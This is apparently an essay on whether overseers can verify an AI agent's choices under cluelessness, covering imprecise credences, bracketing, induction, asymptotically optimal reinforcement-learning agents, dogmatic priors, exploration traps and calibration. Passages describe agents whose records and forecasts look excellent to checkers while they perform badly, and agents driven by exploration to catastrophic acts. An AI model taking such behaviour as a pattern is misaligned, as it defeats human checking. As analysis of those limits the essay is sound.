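The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* replies that the arguments for requiring determinate beliefs are weak, and that indeterminate beliefs support different ways of making decisions. It grants that this alone need not change anyone's priorities much.

If a donor has precise credences, a checker can verify that the donor's choice is optimal in expectation by those credences. A donor who settles on p = 0.35 should give to the malaria charity, and one who settles on p = 0.37 should give to the wish charity. But if the evidence supports both numbers equally well, the checker can verify opposite answers to the same question. The checks then show that each donor is consistent, but they provide very little evidence about which charity to support.

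Other philosophers accept that credences may be imprecise but deny that the sets of probability functions representing them are wide enough to matter. Kollin and colleagues quote Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism and doubt that any reasonable set contains a function on which work to reduce the risks from AI saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. Kollin and colleagues think this is overconfident, because efforts to reduce catastrophic risks can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon. The disagreement is about how wide the range of expected values is and whether it includes zero, and it probably has to be settled separately for each choice.

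### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far, the agent has known what could happen and been unsure how likely it was. But some possibilities that matter haven't occurred to anyone. The agent can be fairly sure that such possibilities exist, but it can't add them to its model the way it could add silt once somebody pointed out the omission. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss reasoning under this kind of unawareness in their book *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021).

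The agent could add a catch-all entry for everything it has not thought of, but it would have very little basis for assigning that entry a probability and a value. Suppose it gives the catch-all a probability of 2 per cent, and can say only that the dam would do between 1,000 units worse and 1,000 units better than the wetland in those futures. The catch-all then contributes anything from −20 to 20 units to the dam's expected lead, enough to reverse it. Kollin and colleagues, who cite a 2021 talk by Joe Roussos on this point, conclude that unawareness calls for very wide sets of probabilities.

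Anthony DiGiovanni takes the argument further in a series of essays begun in 2025. He holds that an agent has an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer one option to another only if it can expect that an idealised version of itself, able to consider all the possible consequences, would share that preference. He thinks we understand the total consequences too coarsely to expect this for any pair of options. If he is right, nobody is justified in claiming that any option is better than another for the world as a whole, and this includes the dam and the wetland.

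If we knew nothing about unknown possibilities, it would be reasonable to assume that they cancel in expectation, as the hurricanes do. But DiGiovanni thinks we have some information about them, and that it is ambiguous. People who try to improve the distant future have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good plan look bad. This record is a reason to expect more such discoveries, but we can't infer from it which plans they will count against.

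*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) replies more practically that if the argument is right, we have no good reason to choose one act over another, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni anticipated this and answers that we have reasons for acting that don't depend on total consequences, such as reasons to be honest or compassionate. If those are the only reasons left, we lose something by ignoring them. And even if we lost nothing by assuming the argument is wrong, that would not be evidence that the dam was the better choice.

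The forum's competition attracted 76 replies to DiGiovanni. DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton judged them and awarded prizes, but reported that their minds had not significantly changed. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was judging criticisms of his own argument and Clifton co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*.

### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Many people would say that the donor should give to the malaria charity, because it clearly does more good for the two children and nobody can tell how it affects the future. Kollin and colleagues call this reasoning "bracketing" and try to turn it into a theory. Unlike discounting, bracketing ignores effects because nobody can tell what they will be, however soon they occur.

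In the bottom-up version, the agent considers each affected person separately, sets aside everyone for whom neither option is determinately at least as good as the other, and adds up the rest. In the top-down version, the agent looks for the largest groups of people for whom the options' totals can be compared, and chooses based on what is best for those groups. In the charity case, both versions set aside future generations and favour the malaria charity by 10 to 1.

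The versions disagree about the next case, in which the agent's set includes every probability of rain from 0 to 1:

| | Rain: Ann, Bob, Cat | Dry: Ann, Bob, Cat | Total in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Plan 2 | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

Plan 2 produces a larger total whatever the weather. But it is better for Bob only in dry weather and better for Cat only in rain, so an agent using bottom-up bracketing sets them both aside and picks Plan 1 for Ann's sake. An agent using top-down bracketing can compare the totals for all three people and picks Plan 2. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

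An entry in the 2026 competition defended the bottom-up version by arguing that reasons to help come from individual people, and that only Ann has a definite complaint in such a case. Aldred's post includes an answer from one of the judges, who uses the name "Twiggy" for whoever would get 20 under the second plan. Twiggy is certain to do worse under the first plan, so Twiggy has a definite complaint too. The verdict therefore depends on how we pick people out. This matters even more when the choice affects who is born, and Kollin and colleagues suggest that it may then be better to compare regions of space and time.

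Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose again that any probability of rain is possible:

| | Rain: Ann, Bob | Dry: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

Bob's interests are indeterminate between A and B, and A is better for Ann, so A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C is better than A for Bob in any weather, and his gain is larger than Ann's loss, so C beats A.

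Critics say that someone who ranks options this way will give up value and get nothing in return. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for D, which is slightly worse than A for everyone. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, and if it refuses again, it can swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards. At the last step it would take C over A, so at the step before it would take B over C. Its first choice is therefore between D and B. D is better for Ann than B, so the agent accepts D, although it could have kept A by refusing every swap.

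Kollin and colleagues answer that the agent should first discard any plan that the unanimity rule excludes at some stage. C beats D on every probability function and is still available, so the agent should not accept D. C also beats A, so the agent should not keep A to the end. That leaves B and C, and the agent chooses B by bracketing. The agent never ends up with D, but it has to pass over D for B even though D ranks above B when bracketing is applied to those two alone. Kollin and colleagues accept this, and they say they are not confident that theirs is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices.

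If A, B and C are all available, Kollin and colleagues recommend a rule that permits all three. So bracketing does not always give the checker a single right answer. When it does, the answer is easier to check because it depends only on effects the agent can compare. But they say we can read their rankings as claims about which option to choose, not about which is better. On this reading, "the malaria charity is the right choice" may be true even if it is indeterminate which charity has the better expected consequences.

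### Judging the rule instead of the choice

Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and the essay it follows reach a similar practical conclusion without a new theory of choice. Suppose an agent gives 95 per cent credence to the view that all consequences count, and 5 per cent to the view that only those we can realistically assess do. If we are clueless about total consequences, the first view gives no guidance, so the agent follows the second. This seems sensible, but the agent still has 95 per cent credence in a view on which nobody can say that the option chosen was the best.

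In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Mogensen propose judging the procedure an agent uses to decide. They argue that a simple rule of thumb that ignores most long-term effects can be a rational way to make ordinary decisions. They also criticise describing cluelessness with imprecise credences, partly because the resulting rules for choice permit too much. Kollin and colleagues reply in a footnote that a description of belief could be accurate even if its implications for choice are unwelcome.

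Thorstad and Mogensen's proposal fits the finding of Jiang and colleagues that an agent with an imperfect model can do better by planning less far ahead. It also makes checking more practical, since people use the same rule many times and can compare its results with another rule's. But they can compare only measured results. A donor's rule might save more children over thirty years than any other rule, but the comparison would still leave out its effects on population and resources.

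## What a finite record can show about an unlimited future

Thorstad and Mogensen want to judge the rules that agents follow, and we can at least compare the records of two rules. Suppose the agent on the river has made a thousand choices over ten years, and all of them went well by every available measurement. Most of us would trust its next choice more. We might also take the ten good years as evidence that its projects will still look good after a hundred years. Both inferences go beyond what anyone has observed. The first real disagreement between the four positions is over the second inference, since those who think a limited stretch of consequences is enough rely on something like it, and pessimists reject it.

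### Hume's problem for a track record

In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what entitles us to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. When we do this, we seem to assume that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. In Henderson's reconstruction of the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume saw only two ways to support this assumption and rejected both. We can't prove it by reasoning alone, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. Bread has always nourished us, but we can imagine that the next loaf won't. We can't support it from experience either, because every argument from past experience to the future already relies on it. Hume concluded that we expect the future to resemble the past out of habit. He did not deny that we make such inferences or that they have served us well.

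Suppose each of the agent's choices has the same chance f of going badly, independently of the others. The probability of a thousand good results in a row is then (1 − f)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5 per cent if f is more than about 0.3 per cent. Such a run is therefore strong evidence that f is small, and this inference rests on arithmetic rather than habit. Henderson describes several replies to Hume of this general kind, which try to prove only that the conclusion is probable. But the calculation assumes that f is the same for the next choice as for the last thousand. f may change if the climate changes in year eleven, or if somebody puts the agent in charge of a much larger river.

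Judging the dam over a hundred years depends on a different resemblance, between early results and late ones. The agent's record contains no examples of this, because only its earliest projects have even ten years of results and none has a hundred. An observer could instead look at dams that other people built a century ago and count how often those that did well in their first decade also did well over the whole century. This would be evidence if the new dam is like the old ones, but only about the effects that somebody measured.

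### Reichenbach's defence of induction

*Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) explains how the philosopher Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction without proving that the future will resemble the past. His "straight rule" estimates an outcome's long-run frequency as its frequency so far. If 950 of an agent's first thousand choices went well, the estimate is 95 per cent. As the record grows, the estimates approach the limit of the frequency, provided that it has one. Otherwise, there is no long-run frequency for any rule to find.

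The share of an agent's choices that are good may never settle toward a limit. If the agent makes one good choice, then two bad ones, four good ones, eight bad ones and so on, the share swings between about one third and two thirds forever.

The standard objection to Reichenbach is that his defence puts no constraint on what we should believe at any finite time. Consider a rule that estimates the frequency as zero for the first million choices, whatever happens, and then switches to the straight rule. It converges to the long-run frequency whenever the straight rule does. So after only a thousand choices, long-run convergence doesn't give us a reason to prefer the straight rule's estimate of 95 per cent to zero, or show how close today's estimate is to the limit. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that Reichenbach's argument needs separate principles about what is rational to infer in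 the short run.

Schulte replies that we can get short-run advice if we aim not only to reach the truth, but also to reach it quickly and seldom change our answer. Aiming for few changes favors predicting green in Schulte's version of Goodman's "grue" puzzle, where emeralds either stay green forever or switch to blue once, at an unknown date. Someone who predicts green until a blue emerald turns up changes her mind at most once, while someone who predicts a switch in 2100 may have to change his mind twice, first when the emeralds stay green that year and again when they turn blue in 2150. A method that ignores the first million choices is presumably also worse, because it delays needlessly.

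This is a good reason to predict green, but it isn't evidence that the emeralds will stay green. A method can have the right answer for centuries without anyone being able to tell. Schulte quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the truth. People who oversee an agent may likewise be right to keep trusting it until it fails, but that gives them no information about when it will fail.

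### Which claims finite evidence can settle

Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam extended this approach to other kinds of question, and his work helped to start a field known as formal learning theory. It treats evidence as an endless stream of observations of which we have seen only the beginning. Each claim is true on some possible streams and false on others. We can then classify claims by what the beginning of a stream could establish:

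- A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite part of the stream would establish it.
- A claim is refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite part of the stream would establish that it is false.
- A claim is decidable in the limit if some method of revising our answer eventually settles on the right one on every possible stream, even if we can never tell that it has settled.

One of Schulte's examples is a physicist looking for a new particle, assuming that her experiments will eventually detect it if it exists. The claim "the particle exists" is verifiable, because one detection is enough. "The particle does not exist" is refutable but not verifiable. Both claims are decidable in the limit, because she can answer "it does not exist" until she detects the particle and "it exists" from then on.

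The table applies the first two tests to claims about an agent. The last three rows concern A and B, the streams of value from two different options, and apply only if an observer can watch both streams.

| Claim | Verifiable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will cause a flood at some time | Yes | No |
| The agent will never cause a flood | No | Yes |
| A's discounted total exceeds B's | Yes | No, because of ties |
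| A's discounted total is at least as high as B's | No, because of ties | Yes |
| A's long-run average is above c | No | No |

The third claim is verifiable because the planners' bound, gᵀ × R / (1 − g), limits the value of everything after the first T periods. Suppose A's total is higher than B's by D. Then A's lead over the first T periods is at least D minus the bound, and once D is more than twice the bound, B can't overturn this lead. With g = 0.9 and R = 1, it takes at most 57 periods to confirm that A's total is higher if D is 0.05, and at most 101 if D is 0.0005. The observer doesn't know D, so she can't say in advance how long she will have to watch.

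If two streams have exactly equal totals, an observer can never confirm the tie, because either stream could still pull ahead by a tiny amount. The claim that no other option is better allows ties, so it can be refuted but not verified. Moore preferred the strict claim that the chosen option is better than every other, which can be verified if there are finitely many options.

The last row covers the case without discounting. Here, A's long-run average is above c if the average value per period eventually stays above c by some fixed margin. The values in any finite number of periods don't affect whether this condition holds, so every finite record, however good or bad, is consistent with either answer.

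The claim is not even decidable in the limit. An adversary who controls the stream and knows our method could supply high values until we answer "yes", as we eventually must, because the claim would be true if the high values continued forever. He could then supply low values until the average has dropped below c and we answer "no". If he repeats this endlessly, the claim is false, because the average keeps falling below c, but we never settle on "no". If we already know that the average approaches some limit other than c, we can use Reichenbach's rule again and answer according to the average so far, and we will eventually settle on the right answer.

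Discounting greatly affects how much an observer can learn by waiting. But the positive result requires the observer to see the outcomes of both options over time, and even an endless record of the dam contains no observations of the wetland. An agent that faces similar choices repeatedly can partly make up for this by sometimes trying a different option, which computer scientists call exploration. For instance, it could dam one tributary and restore the wetland on the next.

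### Agents that eventually choose well

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and repeats this indefinitely. At first, it does not know how its environment produces rewards. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) examines whether an agent could be sure of learning to act optimally in every environment that a computer program could produce. It considers only deterministic environments with rewards between 0 and 1.

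An agent's performance can be measured by the gap between the highest discounted value that any policy could obtain from the agent's present position and the value that its own policy will obtain, with values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, but it must spend a smaller and smaller share of its time on them.

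Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent with a computable discount function is strongly asymptotically optimal. The proof is simple if the discount factor is always 0.9. Suppose the agent has two buttons, "up", which always gives a reward of 0.5, and "down", which always gives 0. Each press of "down" puts the agent's value at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 below the optimal value, so to be strongly asymptotically optimal it must eventually stop pressing "down", say after step 5,000. A second environment is identical through step 5,000, but after that the first press of "down" gives 0 and every later press gives 1. The agent has the same record in both environments, so it never presses "down" again in the second one either. Its value there stays at 0.5, although it could get 0.9 by pressing "down" from then on.

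Hume's problem of induction affects how much reward the agent earns here. If the agent stops checking "down", it can't notice that "down" has improved, but each check loses reward if "down" is still the worse choice.

The paper has two further results about the weaker standard. First, no policy that a computer could carry out meets it, because for any such policy there is an environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent departs from the policy and 0 when it follows it. Lattimore and Hutter do not find this very troubling, because the world doesn't generally seem to be adversarial, though they note that an environment containing another learning agent might be. Second, no policy at all meets the standard under one kind of discounting in which the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter had found a similar growing horizon appealing as a description of how people plan.

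With a fixed discount factor, however, an agent can meet the weaker standard. It keeps an ordered list of all possible environments and acts on the first one that its record has not contradicted. At step n, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and each burst lasts about log n steps. With natural logarithms, it explores on only about 95 of its first million steps. The bursts keep recurring and get longer, so the agent eventually discovers any lasting error in its model that matters. No computer could run this agent, because no general procedure can find the first uncontradicted environment.

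Randomness can also make the strong standard achievable. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the impossibility proof applies to deterministic policies. In the two-button example, the second environment requires a step after which the agent never presses "down". An agent that presses it with a slowly shrinking probability may have no such step, and its expected loss shrinks along with the probability. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent with shrinking exploration probabilities and a bounded horizon meets the strong standard.

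Leike and colleagues study a simpler method called Thompson sampling. The agent picks a possible environment at random, using its current credences as the probabilities. It acts as if that environment were real until it has covered most of its horizon, and then picks again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an intuition for why this works. If the agent picks an environment that is roughly right about which actions are best, it does well. If it picks one that predicts too much reward, it acts on that prediction, earns less, and lowers its credence in that environment. Environments that predict too little reward lose credence when the agent acts on a better one and earns more than they predicted. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap shrinks to zero, as long as the true environment is on the agent's list. They also show that the method fails the strong standard,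 because in some environments the agent keeps returning to an experiment that lowers its reward.

None of these results shows when an agent will become nearly optimal. Leike and colleagues give no rate at which the gap shrinks, and they think a definite rate is probably impossible for such a wide range of environments. Someone who knows that an agent will become nearly optimal therefore doesn't know whether it already has. Reichenbach's rule had the same problem. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) comes closer to what a checker needs. For restricted classes of deterministic environments, it limits the number of steps at which an agent can be clearly suboptimal. But those steps could come at any time. If the limit is fifty and the agent has made thirty such mistakes, it could still make up to twenty more, however long it has gone without one.

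Another problem with these standards is that the gap compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in a state it cannot escape therefore has a gap of zero, however terrible the state, as Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge. If the agent on the river destroys the valley so thoroughly that nothing it does afterwards makes any difference, all its later choices are optimal, so its asymptotic optimality does not show that destroying the valley was the right choice.

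A stricter measure, called regret, compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average regret per step shrinks to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes, meaning that it could start as badly as possible, switch to the best policy, and eventually do nearly as well as if it had followed that policy throughout. They note that this is a very strong assumption with a fixed discount factor, because the environment must then allow faster and faster recovery. The assumption is plausible for an agent learning a game it can restart, but not for one that might drive a species of fish to extinction.

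### A prior that rules out exploration

The agents above explore because their designers built exploration into them, but a Bayesian agent explores only when exploring has the highest expected value according to its credences. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run exactly. It starts with a prior that gives some probability to every environment a computer could describe, updates on what it observes and maximises expected discounted reward.

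Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an unlucky prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, can make such an agent follow almost any policy forever. For example, a prior can make the agent always build dams by combining W, its original mixture of possible environments, with an environment H. H behaves exactly like W as long as the agent builds dams, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. If H has a weight of 0.5 and W has a weight of 0.05, their normalized weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. Since rewards are never more than 1, doing anything other than building a dam has an expected value of at most about 0.09. So as long as the value of building dams under W stays above 0.1, building another one is the agent's only optimal choice.

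However long the agent builds dams, the relative weights it gives H and W stay the same, because both predict exactly the same results. It could find out that H is false by restoring a wetland, but its prior deters it from doing so.

This is a serious problem for the view that we should check the estimate instead of the outcome. Every dam this agent builds is optimal in expectation by its own credences, and anyone can verify the arithmetic. The agent also learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, so a record of its forecasts for dams might look excellent. Yet it could be doing very badly. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior keeps it following a policy that gets only a third of them right, when random guessing would get half.

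A dogmatic prior doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward, because the prospect of losing later rewards can't deter it. Leike and Hutter also mention that a Bayesian agent with an ever-growing horizon becomes strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments where every situation remains reachable. They consider the priors in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would deliberately give a river authority a 91 per cent credence that wetlands lead to permanent disaster. But they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. A milder fear of untried options could also have a similar effect for a long time.

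A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion does not depend on a prior, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets it if we allow every environment a computer could describe. For any policy and any rival, there is a first situation in which they act differently in a way that affects their rewards. One possible environment leads to that situation and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as the policy does, and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so the policy remains Pareto optimal.

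This is very similar to the unanimity rule that Kollin and colleagues use for imprecise credences. If the set of probability functions includes one for every computable environment, the rule permits every policy, including doing nothing. Excluding any policy therefore requires a justification for leaving some environments out, and by Hume's argument it is hard to see how a finite record alone could provide one.

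### Exploration and traps

Responding to dogmatic priors by making sure that the agent always explores enough is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that, under one further assumption, an agent sure to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including ones with an element of chance, will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

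The further assumption, which they call No Heaven, is that the agent's true environment never lets its value approach the maximum. (They say that their results apply to all the asymptotically optimal agents discovered so far even without it.) For the strong standard, the argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although it keeps having opportunities. There is a possible environment that matches its whole record but in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever.
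2. An agent that never makes that extra try is not asymptotically optimal in that environment. So an agent with the guarantee must try every course of action, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring, infinitely often.
3. Suppose one of these courses of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time. The probability of surviving a hundred tries is then at most 37 per cent, and for a thousand tries it is at most about 0.004 per cent. As the number of tries grows without limit, it falls to zero.

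The agent can avoid this outcome only if opportunities of this kind stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that position incapacitated, because an agent with ordinary powers in the real world nearly always has some way of destroying itself. The same proof works for any other event. If the agent keeps having recognisable opportunities to poison the river, with at least some fixed probability of success each time, it will eventually do so.

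One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent with the guarantee would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The theorem does not give a date for the disaster, which may lie far in the future if exploration becomes rare enough. The theorem also depends on the agent not ruling out any computable environment. Engineers usually avoid the problem by assuming that their agent can always return to any earlier situation, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption leaves out the failures that matter most. An agent could instead assume that a few acts, such as poisoning the river, are never worth trying. This seems sensible, but the agent then no longer has a guarantee covering every environment,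 and whoever checks it must ask how its designers knew which acts to exclude.

A Bayesian agent can avoid the danger by giving up exploration when it no longer seems worthwhile. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of one half to the switch never happening. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, there is one chance in four that the second action already gives 1, so trying it once has an expected value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its credence that the switch will never happen rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore never tries again. If the switch happens at step 101, the agent gets only half the reward it could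 have had from then on, and no one can tell this from its record.

Cohen and colleagues think it can be reasonable to stop in this way. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from handing over control, the more likely it is to do so. They prove that, if Mentee's horizon stays bounded and the mentor's policy is among those it considers possible, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple test environment where mistakes could be permanent, Mentee did better than both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

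This guarantee is much weaker than optimality, since Mentee may not learn how well wetlands do if its mentor never tries restoring one. It also requires a mentor whom people can trust not to cause the disaster in question. For flying or surgery, they can choose someone with a long record of avoiding it. Finding a mentor is harder for decisions whose worst effects would take a hundred years to appear, because nobody has a record that covers them.

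## Whether an agent's own forecasts can vouch for its choices

If no mentor has a long enough record, a river authority might turn to the agent's own forecasts as evidence. Suppose the agent on the river predicts in its plan for the dam that after ten years, having seen the results, it will still judge that the dam was the best choice. If the agent is coherent, meaning that its credences obey the laws of probability, this prediction adds nothing to its original estimate.

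### Predicting one's own approval

Suppose the agent estimates the dam's lead over the wetland at 10 units and will receive a survey of the river's silt next year. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a report of light silt, which would raise its estimate of the lead to 30. It gives 0.4 to a report of heavy silt, which would lower the estimate to −20. Its expected estimate for next year is therefore

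0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−20) = 10

which is also its estimate today. This is no coincidence. After each report, the agent's estimate will be an average of the possible leads, weighted by their probabilities given that report. If we average these estimates over the reports, weighted by how likely each report is, we get back the average the agent started with. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale, and *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022) describes a martingale as "constant on average". The estimate will probably move, but the agent cannot expect it to move in a particular direction. If it expected to put the lead at 15 next year, it should already have raised today's figure.

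The agent's credence that it will still favour the dam after the survey is 0.6. It calculated this figure from the same credences that produced its choice, so it can't use the figure to support them. An agent that had never thought of silt would be even more confident of its later approval, because it wouldn't foresee anything that might change its mind.

If the agent can wait for the survey report, it can build the dam if the silt is light and restore the wetland if it is heavy. This raises the expected value, relative to restoring the wetland regardless, from 10 units to 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. The survey is therefore worth up to 8 units, even though the agent expects no change in its estimate on average.

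All this assumes that the agent will respond coherently to new evidence. It might instead predict its later approval because it knows the engineers who run the dam will write the reports. That prediction may well come true, but the approval would then be weaker evidence that the choice was right.

### Calibration

People often judge forecasters by their calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats a basic version of this test, which compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain, as a minimal "sanity check". Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent passes the check, and so does one who says either 0 or 100 per cent each day and is always right. Passing therefore doesn't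 show that a forecaster knows much about the weather, though failing does discredit her.

We can make the test harder by looking only at certain days. The forecaster who always says 50 per cent fails if we look only at days that follow rain, since none of them are wet. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast must be certain of passing every test of this kind in the long run. The test can use any rule that picks each day before anyone knows that day's weather. Let π be the average forecast for the days picked so far, and p the share of them on which it rained. If the rule keeps picking days forever, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to p − π shrinking to zero.

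The proof uses the fact that each day's error (1 for rain or 0 for none, minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero given what the forecaster knew the day before, so the errors are not expected to build up in one direction. Dawid extends the result to forecasts of any quantity whose variance stays within a fixed limit, so it also covers forecasts of how much a series of dams will yield.

The theorem assumes nothing about the actual weather. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no others. This person is coherent, and so is certain of being well calibrated, but Kadane wouldn't expect him to go many days without a wrong forecast.

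Dawid was troubled by what happens when a coherent forecaster does badly. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each evening that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below. After a hundred days, the maximum has exceeded his figure 80 times. By his own credences, a result at least that high was as unlikely as 80 or more heads in a hundred tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of about one in 1.8 billion. Most people would tell him to start naming higher temperatures. But he already took the whole record into account when he chose tomorrow's figure, and he still thinks it as likely to be too low as too high, so he would be incoherent if he now corrected it.

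Dawid advises forecasters to be incoherent. He thinks they should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program, and change or replace them after a clear failure. He admits that nothing guarantees the replacement will do better. Kadane asks what finite run of results should count as a failure, since no finite run settles what happens in the limit. That is a fair question about the theorem, but in practice a forecaster can choose a probability threshold in advance, and a probability of one in 1.8 billion would fall below any sensible threshold.

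*The calibration question* (1984) criticises the long-run standard of calibration as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. Someone might reply that a good record with similar dams is some reason to trust the forecast for one dam. But that record can't include the agent's forecasts for options it rejected, such as the wetland.

### No forecaster is calibrated whatever happens

Dawid doubted that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence of results. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none could. He imagines that the probability of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is a, the probability of rain is a + ½ when a is at most ½, and 1 − a when a is higher. A forecast of 30 per cent makes the chance of rain 80 per cent, and a forecast of 70 per cent makes it 30 per cent. No forecast matches the probability that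 it produces. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, describes a simpler case, in which an adversary makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half.

Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. If the agent announces that its dam has made floods unlikely, people may pave the flood plain and make floods more likely. An accurate forecast may still be possible. Suppose a forecast of p makes the true probability of a flood 0.5 − 0.5p. A forecast of one third is then accurate. At least one forecast must be accurate whenever the true probability varies continuously with the forecast, and Oakes's adversary avoids this only because the true probability jumps as the forecast passes ½. Belot also notes that forecasters who pick their forecasts at random can win some versions of the game. Such methods can work without any understanding of the weather,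 which is another reason not to be too impressed by calibration alone.

### Certainty of success

A theorem closely related to Dawid's concerns an agent that sees an endless series of results, one at a time, and considers a claim about the whole series. If the agent is coherent, it is certain that its credence in the claim will approach 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot argues that this certainty is a defect.

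An example shows what worries him. An agent records whether a river floods each year, and wants to know whether the floods will ever stop for good. It gives a credence of ½ to the view that every year, forever, has an even chance of a flood. It gives the other ½ to the view that the floods come in the same way until a last one, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ of falling in year n. In fact, the river floods in years 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so the floods never stop, and the agent keeps changing its mind forever. Its credence that the floods will stop for good climbs during each dry spell, reaching just over ½ in years 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, and drops when the river floods the next year. In year 8, for instance, it falls from about 0.50 to about 0.01.

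The agent gave this exact sequence a probability of zero. That is not a fault, because it gave zero to every exact sequence in which the floods go on forever. Belot objects that the agent also gave zero to the whole set of sequences that would fool it, although those sequences are typical in one mathematical sense.

That sense comes from topology, a branch of mathematics that studies limits without a measure of distance or probability. One way to explain it is with a game in which two players build an endless flood record by taking turns adding a finite number of years. The first player wants the agent to learn the truth from the record, and the second wants the record to mislead it. The second player can always win by adding a dry spell long enough to bring the agent's credence above ½, and then a flood. A set of records is typical if the second player has a strategy that always forces the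 finished record into it.

Belot proves that the same thing happens to every open-minded agent, meaning one whose credence in the claim could still end up on either side of ½, whatever it has seen so far. He objects that a coherent agent must be certain that it won't fail, even if it can work out exactly which records it would fail on. If we revise the agent to give those records some credence, there will be other records it would fail on, and it will be just as certain of avoiding them. He doesn't blame agents for the failure itself, since other open-minded methods also fail on typical records. Banning open-minded agents wouldn't help either, because every forecaster, open-minded or not, is miscalibrated on typical records, even when we only sort its forecasts into those below one half and the rest.

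Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that "typical" in this sense has little to do with what we should expect. Suppose the two players are recording coin tosses. On every turn, the second player can add enough heads to bring their share above 99 per cent, then enough tails to bring it below 1 per cent, going further each time. So in a typical record, the share of heads swings forever between nearly 100 per cent and nearly zero. Anyone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that this won't happen. An agent that gave every untypical set a probability of zero would be certain that it will, before seeing a single toss, and no evidence could change its mind, so it would hardly be modest. Belot never states such a rule, and Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it from his examples, but they seem right that topology is a poor guide to what is likely.

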